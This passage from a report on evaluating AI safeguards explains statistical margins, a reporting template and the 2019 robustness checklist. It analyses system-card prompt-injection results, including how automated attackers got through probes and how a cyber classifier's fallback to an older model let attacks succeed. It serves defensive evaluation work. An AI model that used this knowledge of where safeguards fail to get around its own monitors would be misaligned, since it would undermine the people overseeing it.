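| Searches against the bare system and the full stack, with replays against the other six configurations | 600 | Adaptive results for those six |
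| The full stack with and without the filter | 600 | Everything about the other two defenses |

A company making a single decision, such as whether to drop the filter, should usually choose the last row. It keeps the comparison the decision depends on and lets the attacker adapt to both configurations. A company still choosing among several stacks can replay old attacks against all eight configurations, discard the configurations those attacks break, and search for new attacks only on the rest.

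An evaluator can halve the number of searches by looking for attacks only with the defense off and then replaying those attacks with it on. As explained earlier, this tends to overstate what the defense contributes.

### Margins of error and zero successes

Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed with a defense off, and 5 of another 100 succeed with it on. For two independent samples of *n* attempts with success rates p₀ and p₁, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

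1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/*n* + p₁(1 − p₁)/*n*).

The measured 5-point fall in attack success has a margin of error of 7 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a 12-point fall to a 2-point rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 10% to 5%, the evaluator needs about 430 attempts per configuration.

If the evaluator pairs the runs by replaying the same 100 attacks, and the 5 that succeed with the defense on also succeed with it off, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. But the verdict changed on only five attacks. If the defense did nothing and a change in either direction were equally likely, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16. The margin formula is unreliable with so few changes, but readers can judge the result for themselves if the report gives the counts. In an adaptive test, each configuration receives its own prompts, so the evaluator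 can pair the runs by behavior but not by prompt.

A result of zero also needs an interval. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after zero successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed at least once 78% of the time. The 3/*n* limit applies only to attacks like those tested.

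These margins cover only random variation from sampling. Bounite and Iklassov's test gives a separate margin for details such as the order of an agent's tools.

### A short template

Seven items are enough for a reader to check most on/off claims. The example in the table is invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Rise in attack success if the company drops the filter, for an adaptive attacker with 50 calls |
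| Meaning of "off" | Requests skip the filter and go straight to the model |
| Configurations | Full stack, and full stack without the filter |
| Attack effort | The same methods, from scratch in each configuration, with three runs per behavior |
| Test assets | 100 behaviors, 40 of them unpublished; model version; thresholds; grader, with its error rate on 200 human-labeled answers; number of failed runs |
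| Result and interval | 12% with the filter and 19% without, a rise of 7 points (95% interval: −2 to 16) |
| False refusals | 2.1% with the filter and 1.4% without, from 1,500 harmless requests each |

(The interval counts the 300 searches in each configuration as 134 independent ones, as above, and ignores the gain from pairing behaviors.)

A developer could truthfully summarize this result as "no significant effect", and a hurried reader would conclude that the company can drop the filter. Reporting the interval prevents that mistake because it includes a 16-point rise. If a stage receives only some of the inputs, the report also needs the routing counts that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend. A safety case like those the UK AI Security Institute has illustrated needs the same information, especially how hard the remaining defenses were attacked.

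### The 2019 checklist

Earlier attempts to standardize such tests began with image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) drew up a checklist from a series of failed defenses. They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations they knew of. Many items check the attack rather than the defense. For example, attack success should never fall when the attacker may change more of the image, and it should reach 100% when there is no limit. If doubling the length of the search raises success, the search stopped too early. *AutoDojo*'s attack on PIGuard fails this check, since twelve rounds did better than six.

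Developers often add parts alongside a defense to compensate for its side effects rather than to provide security. In their checklist's item on ablation, Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the defense, keeping those parts, and attacking what remains. If the attack still fails, the added parts are probably interfering with it. This test could have exposed the exponential and logarithm that cancelled each other out in one of the defenses described earlier.

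Another checklist item is to calculate attack success by taking the best attack for each input and then averaging over inputs. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50 of 100 behaviors and attack B succeeds on the other 50. Reporting only the best overall attack gives 50%, but an attacker who has both can succeed on all 100. Averaging the best attack for each input also settles comparisons in which one defense does better against A and another against B.

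The first item on the checklist is a warning against following the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could satisfy all of them, and some of the strongest defenses of the time did not. Carlini and colleagues also expected common mistakes to change, and in some ways the mistakes have. For example, graders cause many of the errors in tests of language models, but the checklist has no item on them because image collections come with correct labels.

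The warning also applies to the seven-item template above. JBShield's developers could have filled in every line and still reported 0%, because their attack was too weak.

### Three on/off tests from one system card

Anthropic publishes some of its results both with and without a safeguard, which makes them good examples to read closely. Its September 2026 system card reports prompt injection tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in three settings. The safeguard is a set of probes that inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic released a successor to the model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

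| Setting | What the evaluators switched | Attacker | Attempts | Attack success, off | Attack success, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Probes | Trained automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | Probes | Trained automated attacker | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use | Probes and a classifier for tool calls | Attacks developed against an older model | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

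The security company Gray Swan trained its attacker on the coding test's 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new models. The probes lowered the success rate per attempt by 44 percentage points, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. Anthropic rightly reported both results, because the first is relevant to an attacker who gets one try and the second to one who can keep trying.

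The choice of scale looks even more important given the results from an older, weaker version of the attacker. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts without probes and 2.05% with them, and in 31 scenarios without probes and 18 with them. The probes lowered the success rate per attempt by six times as many percentage points against the stronger attacker, but they protected 13 scenarios against the weaker attacker and only 2 against the stronger one. The proportional reduction was nearly the same for both, with 22% to 23% of the original success rate remaining.

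### Attacks that reached a different model

The 44-point figure mostly reflects attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker and the probes off, Fable 5.1's classifier for cyberattacks sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that every successful attack came through that model. Attacks therefore succeeded on about 89% of those requests and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

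So a defense against one threat, misuse for hacking, probably increased the system's exposure to another. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the classifier determined which requests were handed over, and Fable 5.1 might have done worse on those than on the requests it kept. Testing Fable 5.1 with the cyber classifier off would show whether the classifier increased the exposure. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

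A test with fixed attacks did not show this effect. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and model developers, using 1,804 attacks that people had written in public competitions and that worked on several models. The fallback looked harmless on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that the older model answered (about 0.06%) and in 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered (about 0.07%).

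In the same benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against the most robust model from another company. The Claude models ran without probes, while the other companies' models ran as sold, possibly with extra safeguards. Any extra safeguards that worked would have lowered the competitors' rates, so Fable 5.1's lead on these attacks is credible. The comparison doesn't measure how much any safeguard contributed. Anthropic also left out models that the competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look weaker than the rest.

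The probes' effect also varied by model. With extended reasoning on, they lowered the stronger attacker's success rate by 73 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 but by only 4 for Claude Sonnet 5, whose rate without probes was already much lower, at 19.47%. For Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, the older attacker succeeded more often with probes (0.20%) than without (0.15%). These rates correspond to about 16 and 12 successes in 8,000 attempts, so the difference is no evidence that the probes do harm.

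### Too few successes to measure an effect

In the computer-use test, the attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) both with the probes on and with them off. The probes had almost nothing to prevent, so the result is evidence that Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker, but it doesn't support any conclusion about the probes.

Safeguards had more room to reduce attack success on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attackers given 200 attempts in a similar setting succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14. Anthropic's later tests use 14 scenarios, so the 21-point drop probably comes from three scenarios. If the safeguards made no difference and three outcomes changed by chance, all three would favor the safeguards one time in eight.

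The browser result has a different problem because its "off" configuration doesn't exist in the product, Claude Cowork, where the probes always run. Anthropic discloses this and explains that it switched the probes off to compare the raw model with its strongest safeguards. Customers instead decide whether to turn on auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block tool calls. To judge what auto mode adds, they would need a result for the probes alone, but the comparison switches the probes and the classifier together.

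As Anthropic argues, an attack has to defeat both layers, because one inspects incoming text and the other inspects outgoing actions. But the two layers may still miss the same attacks.

The 0% is also less precise than it looks. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. But they came from 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, and attempts in the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If we count scenarios rather than attempts, up to about 2.7% of them could be vulnerable. The attacks were also developed against Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode. The test supports the claim that auto mode stops attacks that still work on the unprotected system. This is useful to know, but weaker than the claim that auto mode stops prompt injection.

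### Figures without the other half

Many published figures cover only one configuration or only one kind of error. Anthropic's 2025 result for its first constitutional classifiers compared two configurations, but the meaning of "on" has since changed. Fable 5.1's classifiers often pass the request to an older model instead of blocking, as the early classifiers did. An evaluator comparing the two generations therefore has to decide whether an answer from the older model counts as a stopped attack.

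In mid-2026 a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Because this figure covers a single fixed attack, it supports only the conclusion that the company corrected a known weakness.

Five weeks later Anthropic went in the other direction and loosened its biology safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut blocks by about 85% to reduce false refusals, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. That figure covers all blocks, whether or not they were mistakes. If nearly all the earlier blocks were mistakes, researchers gained a lot at little risk, but the 85% could also include harmful requests that now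 get through. Readers need the attack success rate before and after the change to tell these cases apart.

Anthropic says it sets a "safety margin" around what its classifiers should catch, and accepts that a wider margin blocks more harmless requests. It set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so comparing attack success across these models is subject to the threshold problem that Shaw describes.

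Developers sometimes publish only the results with safeguards off. For hacking skills, Anthropic reports results only for Mythos 5.1, with all safeguards off, because it wants to know what the model could do for someone with that access. It omits Fable 5.1 because the classifiers intervene so consistently that its scores would nearly match those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, refused malicious agent tasks less often than any other model in the comparison. That test also ran without the additional safeguards used in the product, so the refusal rate describes the model alone and not what a customer would get.

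Outside testers usually measure the other half of the on/off comparison, the full stack. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known software exploits. It never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by combining Fable 5.1's output with that of a less capable model. Anthropic expects less capable models to do about as well unaided, which would mean that Fable 5.1 contributed nothing. Running the less capable model alone with the same effort would test this, with Fable 5.1 as the component switched off.

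### What developers keep back

Developers have reasons to publish less than an evaluator would like. When Anthropic asked one of its models to review the alignment chapter of the Fable 5.1 system card, the company listed three kinds of information it didn't want to disclose: commercially sensitive details, anything that would draw attention to ways of misusing the model, and claims it could not yet support. The reviewing model judged the chapter accurate but noted that the list of blind spots omitted some gaps known inside the company. It is good that Anthropic published the review, but a developer's own model is hardly an independent auditor.

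Security concerns also limit which defenses outside evaluators can switch off. Anthropic gives some of them versions of its model with and without harmlessness training. But as its models have become more capable, it has begun to require outside evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers on. This protects the model from theft and misuse during testing, but it also means that only Anthropic can measure what the classifiers contribute, so readers have to rely on the company for results with the classifiers off.

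Carlini and colleagues assume that attackers know how a defense works, which is a long-standing principle in cryptography. They let a defense rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. By that standard, a company may keep a random key or a set of test prompts private, but it should not count an undisclosed classifier design as protection.

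Developers can publish much of what a reader needs while giving attackers very little help. The number of attempts, the successes in each configuration and the share of requests that another model answered reveal no working prompt. Publishing these numbers also helps expose mistakes. Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had labeled runs in earlier system cards as having no extended reasoning when a changed default had switched it on. Anthropic published corrected results under the right labels, so anyone who had relied on the old comparison could revise it.
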